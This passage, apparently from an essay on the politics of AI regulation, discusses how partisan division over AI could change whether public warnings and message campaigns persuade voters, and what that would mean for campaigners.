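The current openness may not last either. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* reports that public opinion is already divided and that politicians could exploit the divisions, partly because people apply their party's familiar ideas about companies and markets to AI. Trump has opposed slowing AI down, although Hawley and other Republicans have sent their voters a different message. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). If they pass an AI bill and Trump vetoes it, voters will get a much clearer cue than they have had so far.

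Nearly all the experiments on AI messages, including GovAI's arms-race survey and the work of Hoes and Gilardi, took place before any partisan fight over AI. If Tappin and colleagues are right about how people combine messages and party cues, a warning about AI should have about the same effect as it does now, but Republicans' support for a law would start lower once their leader opposed it. If AI becomes as divisive as the issues Druckman and colleagues described to their participants, the warning may no longer persuade people whose party rejects it.

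In the first case, campaigners could keep improving their message after the parties split. In the second, they would do better to recruit politicians from both parties beforehand, so that voters don't come to see AI regulation as one side's cause.
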